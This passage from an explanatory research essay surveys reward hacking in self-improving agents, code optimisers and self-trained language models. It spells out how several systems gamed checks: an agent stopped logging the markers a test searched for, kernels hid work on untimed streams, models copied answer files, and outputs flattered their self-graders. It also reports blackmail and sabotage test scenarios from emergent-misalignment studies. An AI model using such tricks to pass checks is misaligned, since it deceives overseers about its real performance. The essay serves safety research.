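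Two agents stood out over the 150 rounds. Agent 96, whose lineage had tried legitimate fixes such as deleting invented results from the model's text, scored 1.67. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Although the instructions had told agents not to change the markers, it had stopped writing them to the log and recorded tool use in a different format. Because the test searched for markers and found none, it gave the agent full marks even though the model still invented tool use.

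Agent 114's cheat worked much as H59's did. H59 wrote its name into a list that Eurisko's crediting procedure read, and agent 114 changed a log that the test read, so neither had to change the scoring code. But H59 took credit for other rules' successes, while agent 114 hid its own failures.

It is hard to tell whether the agent intended this result. A comment in its new code describes the change as a move to a "structured format", but a programmer might describe harmless tidying the same way. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, so the agent could not have read how the test used the markers. They report that agents gamed the score more often when the checking code was visible, which suggests that some agents used what they read about the test, though the paper gives no rates. Selection would favour agent 114 either way, because agents with high scores are more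 likely to become parents.

### How often do such changes occur?

A *harness* is the code around a language model that runs its tools, manages its memory and records its results. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to search the published records of five systems for harness changes that broke one of seven conditions, such as the condition that a record must match what happened. Their example is a two-line edit that overwrites an agent's measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it.

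It flagged at least one problem in 63.1 percent of rounds for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 73.6 percent for HyperAgents, a successor. AFlow, which searches for good sequences of steps for agents to follow, had the lowest rate, 18.3 percent. Flagged changes also survived selection. The final best agents carried an average of 3.5 flagged changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in HyperAgents, some of them from the first ten rounds.

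These rates count suspicious edits, an unknown share of which raised a score. The conditions deliberately ignore the agent's intent and whether the change helped it. The real runs have no verified labels. In a test with planted edits, the auditor caught 74.9 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless ones. If each harmless edit independently had that chance of being flagged, a round with ten of them would have a 48 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The true risk is probably lower, because the harmless edits planted in the test closely resembled tampering. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on benchmarks it had not been selected on are hard to explain if its gains came mainly from tampering.

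Selection on a score can even coincide with less cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured how often successive agents in one self-improving line cheated on 38 held-out tasks that involved writing fast code for graphics processors. It reports that the rate fell along the line, although the score used for selection did not measure cheating. It does not identify which changes caused the fall.

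Later systems have mostly changed how selection works. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its *clade*, meaning the agent and its descendants. This rewards changes whose benefits appear later, but a descendant that damages the test would also raise its ancestors' ratings. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each change on comparisons between agents instead of one agent's failure on one task. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that the Darwin and Huxley machines and HyperAgents all keep the evaluation criterion fixed, where the agents cannot change it. Agent 114 shows that a fixed criterion can still fail if it relies on a record the agent writes.

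### Code optimisers that fooled the clock

Automated code optimisers provide better-measured cases. Several write *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics processors. A kernel must give the right answer and run fast, and both seem easy to check.

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI, some of whose researchers had worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for its AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to evolve kernels. Outsiders could not confirm the speedups, and the company then admitted that the system had found a memory exploit that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). When *EvoEngineer* (2025) retested the released kernels, the speedup fell from 1.13 to 0.82, which is slower than the standard code, and the number of successes fell from 63 to 22.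 A rerun with the flaw repaired reached a median speedup of 1.10, so the method did produce modest gains without the exploit.

A graphics processor can run several streams of work at once, but the test in *CUDA-L1* (2025) at first timed only one. Of 250 kernels that a trained model wrote, 82 moved work to untimed streams, and the apparent overall speedup was 18-fold. Making the timer wait for all streams fixed this. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), agents exploited a benchmark that timed the same calculation repeatedly. A kernel could store a result under the memory address of its data and return that result the next time. The designers now move the data before each repetition to prevent this.

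Other systems were rewarded for work that already existed. A model in *Kevin* (2025) copied the reference program it was supposed to improve. The copy earned a reward for giving the right answers at exactly the original speed. Sometimes the model wrote a faulty kernel and added an instruction to run the reference program if it failed.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early runs in which agents meant to analyse contracts found files containing the expected answers from previous evaluations and copied them, scoring 47 out of 47. Without the files and the tools for reading them, the same agent skill scored 32 out of 47 (68.1 percent). Across six sets of tasks, runs that used the exploit always scored 100 percent, while clean runs scored between 35.3 and 88.9 percent.

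### Training on majority answers

Many mathematical problems have no recorded solution that a model could train on. A common substitute is to ask the model the same question many times, treat its most frequent answer as correct and reward every response that matches it. This can work because the most frequent answer is usually more accurate than a single response.

Rewarding a model's most common answer can also reinforce mistakes. Suppose 14 of a model's 32 responses to a question give 7, ten give the correct answer, 12, and the rest are scattered. The reward goes to the 14 responses that give 7, so 7 becomes more common in the next round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that maximising such a reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right.

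In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using 32 responses to each question. On three sets of training problems, the model's accuracy on separate competition problems peaked at roughly double its starting level. On two of the sets, it matched a model trained on the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the measured reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

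The proof above does not fully explain this collapse. If the model only learned to give its most frequent answer to each question every time, accuracy would settle at the share of questions on which that answer was right. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found something similar when training Qwen2.5-7B on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition: agreement rose quickly to its limit, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. Accuracy collapses only if the model takes a further shortcut and gives the same answer to every question. This earns the full reward without any mathematics, and because one network answers all the questions, a habit rewarded on one can spread to the others.

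The collapse occurs in more than one model. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three Qwen models trained on their own majority answers to a standard set of mathematical problems. A variant that compared answers to each question with answers to a rephrased version stayed stable. A model's prior knowledge also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen models learned useful mathematics and science from rewards of this general kind. Llama models, which had less training relevant to these subjects, failed unless the researchers first trained them on worked reasoning.

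### Training on a model's own grades

A model can also judge each answer separately. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had Qwen3-4B-Base solve school mathematics problems and then asked the same model whether the answer was correct. The reward was

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{problem}, \text{solution})$$

so an answer earned more the more confidently the model approved of it. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost exactly as it did in training on the true answers.

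When training continued much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic. Some repeated the final answer over and over, and others included a statement that the only logical conclusion was that the answer was correct. Rentschler and Roberts compare this to survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given.

Averaging four judges' scores made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the true answer in some gradings prevented it. Accuracy stayed stable when 10 percent of gradings included the answer and fell only slightly when 1 percent did.

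The logarithm may explain why so little was enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a persuasive wrong solution raises the probability of "Yes" from 90 to 99 percent. Its reward rises by about 0.1. If a judge that has seen the true answer gives "Yes" a probability of one in a million, the same solution gets a reward of about −14. Even if this happens in one grading in a hundred, it lowers the average reward by about 0.14, which is more than the persuasion adds.

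A judge does not have to learn to favour its own work for accuracy to collapse. Accuracy also peaked and then fell when the judges were two other models, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, whose weights never changed. The model being trained had found weaknesses in both judges, and neither gained anything by approving wrong answers.

### Writing both the code and the tests

A model that writes both programs and their tests can pass by writing easy tests, even though programs seem safer to train on than arguments because a computer can run them. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, call this "self-collusion" and use two models to avoid it. One writes code and gets a higher reward when the code passes, while the other reads the code, writes tests and gets a higher reward when the code fails.

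Their formulas show why they split the jobs. Let *P* be the share of tests that the code passes and *V* the share of tests that are valid. Leaving aside a store of old failed tests, the rewards for the coder and the tester are

$$R_{\text{code}} = P, \qquad R_{\text{test}} = \tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-P)$$

A single model that received the sum of the coder's and tester's rewards would get ½ + ½*V* + ½*P*. It would get 1.5 for valid tests that its code always passes, but only 1.25 for valid tests that its code fails half the time. Harder tests would reduce its reward as a coder more than they increased its reward as a tester, so it would have an incentive to write easy ones.

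It is much less clear how often models drift this way. Wang, Yan and colleagues assert that a single model with access to the code will write trivial tests, but they did not train one. The single model they did train saw only the problem description when writing tests, and its average scores on three programming benchmarks were almost as high as those of a model trained on human-written tests.

| Size of model | Untrained | Human-written tests | One model, unable to see the code | Opposed coder and tester |
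|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.2 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| 3 billion | 60.8 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
| 7 billion | 68.4 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

Trivial tests did appear in another experiment, in which the tester was a separate model rewarded only for valid tests. Easy tests are more likely to be valid, so this reward favored them. The tester was not colluding with the coder, since it shared none of the coder's reward. The coder's reward still rose because the tests no longer challenged it.

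An earlier system, described in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), did use one model to write both code and tests. The paper argues that rewarding tests merely for passing correct code would encourage trivial ones. The system's designers therefore rewarded tests for distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones, and used trusted tests to determine which programs were correct. Here too, the paper predicts drift toward trivial tests but does not measure it.

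### Which of the old predictions have come true?

The cases differ in what the system scored and in what the cheating part could change.

| Case | What the system scored | What the part could change | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| H59 in Eurisko | The Worth of discoveries under a rule's name | The list of discoverers | False credit |
| Agent 114 (Zhang and colleagues) | Markers in the model's text | The log that carried the markers | Damaged measure |
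| Kernels in *CUDA-L1* | Time on one stream | Which stream did the work | Damaged measure |
| Copied programs in *Kevin* | Correct answers and speed | Only its own code | False credit |
| Majority answers (Shafayat and colleagues) | Agreement between responses | All of the responses | Mutual reward, by design |
| Self-grading (Rentschler and Roberts) | The judge's confidence in "Yes" | The text the judge read | Misled judge |

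Today's self-improving systems have clearly repeated Lenat's experience in one respect. When a part can write to something its score depends on, selection can find and keep a change that raises the score without improving the work. Agent 114 is the best match because it belonged to a system that, like Eurisko, rewrites its own parts.

H59 took credit for others' discoveries, and this has weaker modern parallels. Copying the kernel earned a reward for a program somebody else had written, but it involved no forged record of authorship, because the score did not depend on who wrote the code. The audit by Wang, Zhang and Shao has a category for false attribution to a producer or source, which matches what H59 did almost exactly. This category accounts for 48 percent of the findings in AFlow, but that is only about ten findings. A language model flagged all of them, and they may not have raised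 any score.

Miller and Drexler predicted that banning direct self-reward would lead to groups of rules that reward each other. Majority training somewhat resembles this, since each response helps make the others count as correct. But its designers chose to reward agreement, whereas Miller and Drexler expected mutual reward to evolve as a way around a ban on self-reward. The responses also come from one network, so there are no separate parts to reward each other. A model that drifted toward writing easy tests for its own code would be closer to the prediction, but that drift has only been argued for, not measured directly.

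None of these experiments shows a kickback, in which a part rewards the judge that favours it and so gives that judge more influence. Self-grading does not qualify, because the judge received no reward for saying "Yes". In the experiment with four judges, each had a fixed weight, so no solution could increase the influence of a judge that favoured it. Testing the prediction would take a system in which judges compete for influence and parts can affect the outcome. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* comes close, because its evaluators evolve alongside the agents, but it promotes a new evaluator only after checking it against known correct answers, which blocks the most obvious way for a kickback to work.

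### Where outside checks kept improvement honest

Some systems improved for a long time without this trouble. In the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, the model trained on true answers kept improving on the hard problems well after the self-trained one had collapsed. Both runs used the same starting model and training method, but their rewards came from different sources. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main runs also relied on an outside check, since an agent's code had to pass tests the agent had not written. The gains over 80 rounds largely held when the benchmark or language model was changed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the best agent solved 59.5 percent of a set of SWE-bench problems, compared with 19 percent for the original agent's code.

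An adversary can strengthen a check of this kind. In one example from Wang, Yan and colleagues, a program had to find every distinct set of three numbers with a given sum. It passed all the human-written tests but could list the same set twice. A tester trained as an adversary learned to supply lists with many repeated numbers, which exposed the fault. The tester could not gain by requiring wrong answers, because a trusted solution supplied the correct output for each test.

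Proof checkers are stricter still, since they accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) cites AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two Google DeepMind systems that solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal, though they took far longer than human contestants are allowed. The score is only indirect evidence about training, because it does not record what the systems tried along the way. But it shows that a search can solve difficult problems when a persuasive wrong answer gets no credit.

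Outside checks fail where they test less than the designer wants. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, uses language models to evolve programs and keeps those that score well on a test that the user supplies and the system cannot change. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve's mathematical work. When a condition had to hold everywhere but the test checked it only at selected points, the system could find solutions that exploited the gaps between those points.

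Mathematicians using the system on a geometry problem also got perfect scores that came from weak tests or faults in the scoring. According to *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), they could detect these cases because the scoring code stayed the same and only one short function evolved. They could read that function and work out why it had scored so well, much as Lenat did with H59.

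## Can a training procedure create incentives that appear in no reward?

The cheating solutions in AlphaEvolve and the self-improving agents raised the score that those systems rewarded. A training procedure can also favour behaviour that lowers a learner's own reward, if a second process decides which learners to keep. An *inner loop* adjusts each learner to earn more reward, while an *outer loop* compares learners, copies the better ones and drops the others. The designer may build the inner loop to ignore some consequences of a learner's actions, such as their effect on the data it later receives. The outer loop can still select for those consequences if they change the learner's later results.

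In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether a training procedure can create incentives that appear in no reward. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. For example, a program that predicts which articles people will click can become more accurate by predicting better, or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when a learner does not act on it. Changing the training method can then reveal the incentive, even if the reward stays the same.

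### A game against one's own past

Their main test resembles a prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on what it did one step earlier.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the present step, but it lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −½. But the inner loop gives no weight to future rewards, so it should train the learner to defect. Defecting is the intended behaviour in this test, and a learner fails if it cooperates more often than it defects. Cooperating here means giving up reward now to improve one's future circumstances. A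 designer would not want this from a recommender that could improve its future circumstances by changing its users.

A companion test uses prediction instead of a game. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of zero adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and removes the other number's variance from the error at the next step.

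Krueger and colleagues first trained learners with the inner loop alone. In the game, the inner loop was REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. These learners passed both tests and almost never sacrificed present reward.

### What the outer loop changed

They then added *population-based training*, a common way of tuning learners automatically. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Because it copies the learners' parameters as well as their settings, it can directly spread a habit that one learner happens to have.

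Learners often failed both tests when trained with this outer loop in a large population. They failed more often when the outer loop intervened more frequently and when the population grew from 10 to 100 or 1,000 learners. A large population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners, and frequent selection copies them before the inner loop trains away their cooperation.

The outer loop ranked learners only by their reward at the last step of each interval, so it did not succeed by adding up rewards over a long period. Learners failed even when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's current and past actions. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated at the previous step, so it is probably receiving the benefit.

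They illustrate the process with five learners that always cooperate, an outer loop that acts after every move, and no inner training. If one learner switches to defecting, it earns ½ while the others earn 0, so the outer loop copies it over one of them. On the next move the copy earns ½, because the last move in its own game was cooperative, but the original defector earns −½. If we follow the payoffs further, both defectors earn −½ on the move after that, while the three cooperators still earn 0. The outer loop then replaces one defector with a cooperator, and two moves later it replaces the other. Defection spreads briefly and then dies out, even though the outer loop compares payoffs from only one step at a time.

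Two further experiments separated the effect of correlation from the effect of a longer horizon. When Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE as the outer loop and trained it on the sum of rewards over an interval, learners cooperated only if that horizon was longer than one step. They also tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with no outer loop and no weight on the future. The learner mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, and in some longer runs this behaviour persisted for 50,000 steps.

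Q-learning failed because a learner that seldom changes its behaviour mostly observes cooperation after cooperation, worth 0, and defection after defection, worth −½. Its averages therefore overstate the value of cooperating at the present step. To get this result, Krueger and colleagues had to set the initial state to cooperation and give the learner one invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that preparation, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting the weight on future rewards to zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it does not show how often the problem would arise in ordinary use.

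### A recommender that changes its users

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation drew a user, a small neural network chose an article to put at the top, and the user clicked on an article. The network learned to predict the clicks. Showing an article type to a user always increased that type of user's interest in it, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Twenty networks ran in parallel, each with its own copy of the users, and in half of the experiments the outer loop copied the most accurate networks every ten steps.

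Across 20 trials, the outer loop made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users change faster, and users' interests change both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the service.

Any accurate recommender in this simulation keeps showing people what they already like, which strengthens their interest in it, so more drift alone would not reveal an incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared networks at equal accuracy. Networks trained with the outer loop caused more drift than the others above 60 percent accuracy and less below it. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong networks could take advantage of the incentive.

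Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, provide cleaner evidence from the same simulation. They kept the inner training the same and changed the score that the outer loop used to rank networks. One version rated each network as if users still had their original preferences, so a network could not rank higher by changing them. Over 100 runs, users' preferences drifted less with this score than with the usual one, at similar accuracy and with less than 15 percent more training time. Since only the score differed, selection must have caused part of the original drift.

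The incentive to change users' preferences did not cause all of the drift. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were completely random, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. Removing the incentive therefore does not keep preferences from changing.

It is much harder to tell whether any of this happens in real services. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) found that training a recommender for long-term engagement drove simulated users' preferences towards a single point, and that a short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. But *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that it is hard to show that a real recommender has manipulated anyone, partly because people disagree about which changes in a person's preferences are harmful.

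### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a countermeasure called *context swapping*. Several learners run in several copies of the same environment, and each learner moves to a different copy after every step. A learner that gives up reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next.

In the game, this reverses the outer loop's ranking. With the same five learners, four cooperating and one defecting, the defector now always arrives where another learner has just cooperated, so it earns ½ at every step. The learner that follows it cooperates after a defection and earns −1. The outer loop replaces that cooperator with a copy of the defector, so defection spreads.

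Swapping brought cooperation in both tests down to nearly the level of learners trained without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Swapping also worked for Q-learning, where no run settled into mostly cooperating.

Moving networks between copies of the environment failed in the recommender. With the outer loop, it had no significant effect on how far or how fast users changed, and without the outer loop it mainly hampered learning. Unlike the copies of the game, which remain interchangeable, each copy of the news service develops its own users, so a network that moves between them has to serve audiences that want different things.

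In the later and larger experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, swapping slowed drift at first but increased it by the end. The networks learned more slowly because they had to work for many audiences, but this eventually made them predict better, and better prediction speeds up drift in this simulation. They add that each network returns to the same copy after a fixed number of steps, so it can still benefit somewhat from its earlier actions. Swapping therefore weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

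The method also requires many similar environments that do not affect one another. A designer can make as many copies of a game as necessary, but this is not possible with the readers of a real news service.

### When two levels of selection disagree

In the game, training inside each learner favours defection while selection between learners favours cooperation. The *Price equation*, which George Price derived while reworking the theory of how animals evolve to help their relatives, keeps account of such conflicts. For a population divided into groups, it can be written as

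$$\overline{W}\,\Delta\overline{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(W_g, z_g) + \operatorname{E}(W_g\,\Delta z_g)$$

*z<sub>g</sub>* is the share of group *g* with some trait, and $\overline{z}$ is the share in the whole population. Δ is the change over one generation. *W<sub>g</sub>* is the average number of copies that a member of group *g* leaves, and $\overline{W}$ is the average for everyone. Cov is the covariance across groups, which is negative when groups with more of the trait leave fewer copies. E is an average across groups. Both Cov and E weight each group by its starting size. The covariance measures selection between groups, and the E term measures change within them.

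Suppose the trait is free-riding and there are two groups of 100 parts. Every part benefits from the contributors in its own group, but a part that contributes gets one fewer copy.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors at the start | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Free riders at the start | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Copies left by each contributor | 4 | 1 | |
| Copies left by each free rider | 5 | 2 | |
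| Contributors afterwards | 320 | 20 | 340 |
| Free riders afterwards | 100 | 160 | 260 |
| Share of free riders, before and after | 20% → 24% | 80% → 89% | 50% → 43% |

The free riders' share rises within both groups but falls overall, because group A grows much faster. Its members leave 4.2 copies on average, compared with 1.8 in group B and 3 overall. The covariance is −0.36, and the change within the groups contributes 0.16. Their sum is −0.20, and dividing it by the overall average of 3 copies gives a fall of 6.7 percentage points.

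The result depends on how strong selection is at each level. If each free rider leaves two more copies than a contributor in its group, rather than one more, the overall share of free riders rises to 51 percent. If the designer instead cuts both groups back to 100 members after each generation, group A gains nothing from growing faster, and the share rises to 56 percent.

Even in the original example, the contributors' advantage is temporary. If the groups keep growing separately under the same rule, the share of free riders falls to 36 percent in the third generation and then rises, because by then nearly everyone belongs to group A, where free riders are still gaining. Selection between groups can restrain free-riding for long only if something keeps producing groups with different shares of free riders.

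The same equation describes the outer loop in the experiments. Each learner is a "group", *z<sub>g</sub>* is its probability of cooperating, and *W<sub>g</sub>* is the number of copies that the outer loop makes of it. The inner loop lowers *z<sub>g</sub>* between selections, and the covariance is positive when cooperative learners rank higher. A shorter interval gives the inner loop less time to lower *z<sub>g</sub>*, and a larger population gives the outer loop more varied learners to select from. This fits the finding that both changes made failure more common.

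Selection between groups can be useful or harmful, depending on what it favours. In the example it holds back free riders, but in the recommender it favoured networks that changed their users.

### What a causal diagram shows and what it can omit

The Price equation measures the effect of selection but does not identify incentives in advance. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to do that using a *causal influence diagram* of the system. The diagram has one kind of node for the agent's decision, another for its *utility* (what training makes it maximise), and a third for everything else. Arrows show which nodes directly influence which others.

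They define an *instrumental control incentive* as an incentive to influence something because doing so affects utility. For a variable *X* and a decision *D*, such an incentive exists if some alternative decision *d* satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d}\mid pa^D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U\mid pa^D\,]$$

for every optimal policy π\*. The term *pa<sup>D</sup>* stands for what the agent observes when it decides, and *U* is its total utility. *X<sub>d</sub>* is the value that *X* would have taken if the agent had chosen *d*. The left side is therefore the expected utility if *X* changes as though the agent had chosen *d*, while its actual decision still has all its other effects. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence on *X* matters to its utility.

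Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path of arrows from the decision through *X* to utility. In their example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts influence a user's opinions, and those opinions influence clicks. A recommender that maximises clicks therefore has an incentive to change the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the original user, so that changes in the real user's opinions don't affect the reward.

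In the game against one's past, a diagram of a single training step would show no incentive to cooperate. The present move influences the next state, but no arrow leads from that state back to the present reward, which is all that the inner loop maximises. The diagram is correct for the inner loop but gives the wrong prediction for the population. A diagram that predicts what the outer loop favours must include that loop, with the learner's policy as the decision and the number of copies as the utility. A path of arrows then runs from the policy to a move, from that move to the next state and reward, and from the reward to the number of copies. Applying the theorem to this larger diagram reveals the incentive that the smaller one omitted.

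*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) explicitly draws a similar distinction. Its diagrams describe the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises, which may differ from the causal structure of the world that produces the data.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found in *Discovering Agents* that an omission of this kind can also undermine the proposed recommender. Developers usually build a model of users from records of past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the records would change, and so would the model trained on them and the recommender trained on that model's predictions. The recommender would then be adapting to how it influences people, although the original diagram has no path through their changed opinions. Everitt and colleagues specified that the model must predict the original user's clicks, excluding the effect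 of earlier posts, but their diagram does not show whether a real model meets that condition.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. By that definition, a trained network with fixed parameters is usually not an agent, but the network together with its training process is. The definition also suggests testing for an outer loop by changing the effect it might be exploiting, retraining the population, and checking whether the behaviour changes. For example, if past moves had no effect on rewards in the game, cooperating would only reduce a player's score by half a point, and selection should favour defectors.

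Even a complete diagram does not show which loop will prevail. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strengths of incentives, and that the designer must know the causal relationships to use it. In the experiments, whether learners cooperated depended on the interval and population size, but changing either would not change the diagram's arrows.

### Short-sighted training of language models

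None of the work described here repeats the population experiment with language models, but recent research has tested the short-sighted training that the experiment calls into question. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained models so that each step received only its own reward plus an overseer's approval, based on how useful the step seemed for later ones. They prove that such an agent has a control incentive over the current state, reward and approval, but not over later states and rewards.

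In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training rewarded the tests for being correct and the code for passing them, and the reward for the code also reinforced the choice of tests. The model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The designers of the code-writing systems had predicted this drift towards easy tests but had not measured it. Short-sighted training led to lower measured reward, but the code did better on independent tests. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the model was instructed to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

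Another experiment shows how an incentive can return through the way a reward is calculated. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. The model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary under ordinary training, but not under short-sighted training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues then changed the short-sighted training so that the reward for the summary came from the result a fixed copy of the model obtained with it, instead of from the overseer's judgement. The model learned to encode nationality again. Each step still earned only its own reward, but the summary's reward now depended on the loan decision that followed.

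Their theorem covers the training of each step, but not a developer training several such models and keeping the one with the best final results. Brennan and colleagues note that similar selection is already part of training. A forum post, *ai mistake seeding*, speculates about where it could lead. If training rewards a model only for its last response, and raters prefer a corrected mistake to an answer that was right from the start, the inner loop would teach the model to correct mistakes but not to make them. An outer loop that compared models over several rounds could favour those that made mistakes early and corrected them later. The conjecture requires that raters have this preference and that some models already plant mistakes often enough for selection to find them.

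## Does a part that exploits an incentive acquire a lasting motive?

We can know which behaviour a training procedure favours without knowing what lasting effect the procedure has on the learner. The claim that a part has a motive to raise its score can mean three things. The weakest is that the part behaves as if it wanted a high score. A stronger claim is that training has given it a disposition that persists when the score is absent. The strongest is that the part has an internal representation of the score and takes actions it expects will raise the score.

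H59, the Eurisko rule that put its own name on other rules' discoveries, supports only the weakest claim. It read the Worth of conjectures, but nothing in Lenat's account suggests that it read its own. A high Worth led Eurisko to run H59 more often but did not change its code. H59 would presumably have kept adding its name if Lenat had stopped calculating Worth, but it had also done so before it was rewarded, so it did not acquire the tendency through reward.

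Trained networks sometimes give no better evidence of a lasting motive. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), a model's reward rose to nearly 1.0 when its own grades determined the reward, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside check, reward and accuracy both settled at about 0.20. Models whose self-grades did not affect their reward were overconfident, but reward did not inflate their grades further. Reward therefore caused the inflation, but a habit of giving high grades would explain it as well as the pursuit of reward.

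Such explanations are often impossible to tell apart from behavior in training alone. For example, three coding agents might all have learned to end the program before the tests run when they cannot solve a problem, which the grader counts as a pass. But each has learned something different about what to do more generally.

| Situation | Knows only this trick | Does whatever passes the tests | Does whatever it expects the grader to reward |
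|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Cheats | Cheats | Cheats |
| The trick stops working | Tries it anyway | Looks for another cheat | Looks for another cheat |
| The agent learns that the grader now rewards admitting failure | Tries the trick | Cheats | Admits failure |

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes something close to the situation in the middle row. EleutherAI trained models on some ways of cheating and tested them on others. GPT-OSS models then cheated more on the new problems whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked. The GPT-OSS models had evidently done more than memorise a few tricks, but the result does not show whether they were trying to pass the tests or to satisfy the grader.

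### Does cheating spread to other conduct?

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether a model that learns to cheat at programming also behaves badly elsewhere. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model act against its developers' intentions in unrelated situations.

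MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about several cheats, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that described them. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training where the cheats worked. One cheat ended the program early, another made every comparison return "true", and another altered the test report to show failures as passes.

Six tests then measured the model's conduct. In one, the model learns that a company is about to install a system that could detect misaligned AI, and it has information it could use as blackmail to prevent this. In another, it works as a trading assistant whose role will expand if one more human colleague is caught breaking the rules, and it could invent a violation.

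Models that had learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research. The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but this did not lead to wider misconduct.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both findings with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and combined ten measures of misconduct into one score. Five runs without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs inoculated with the added instruction that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

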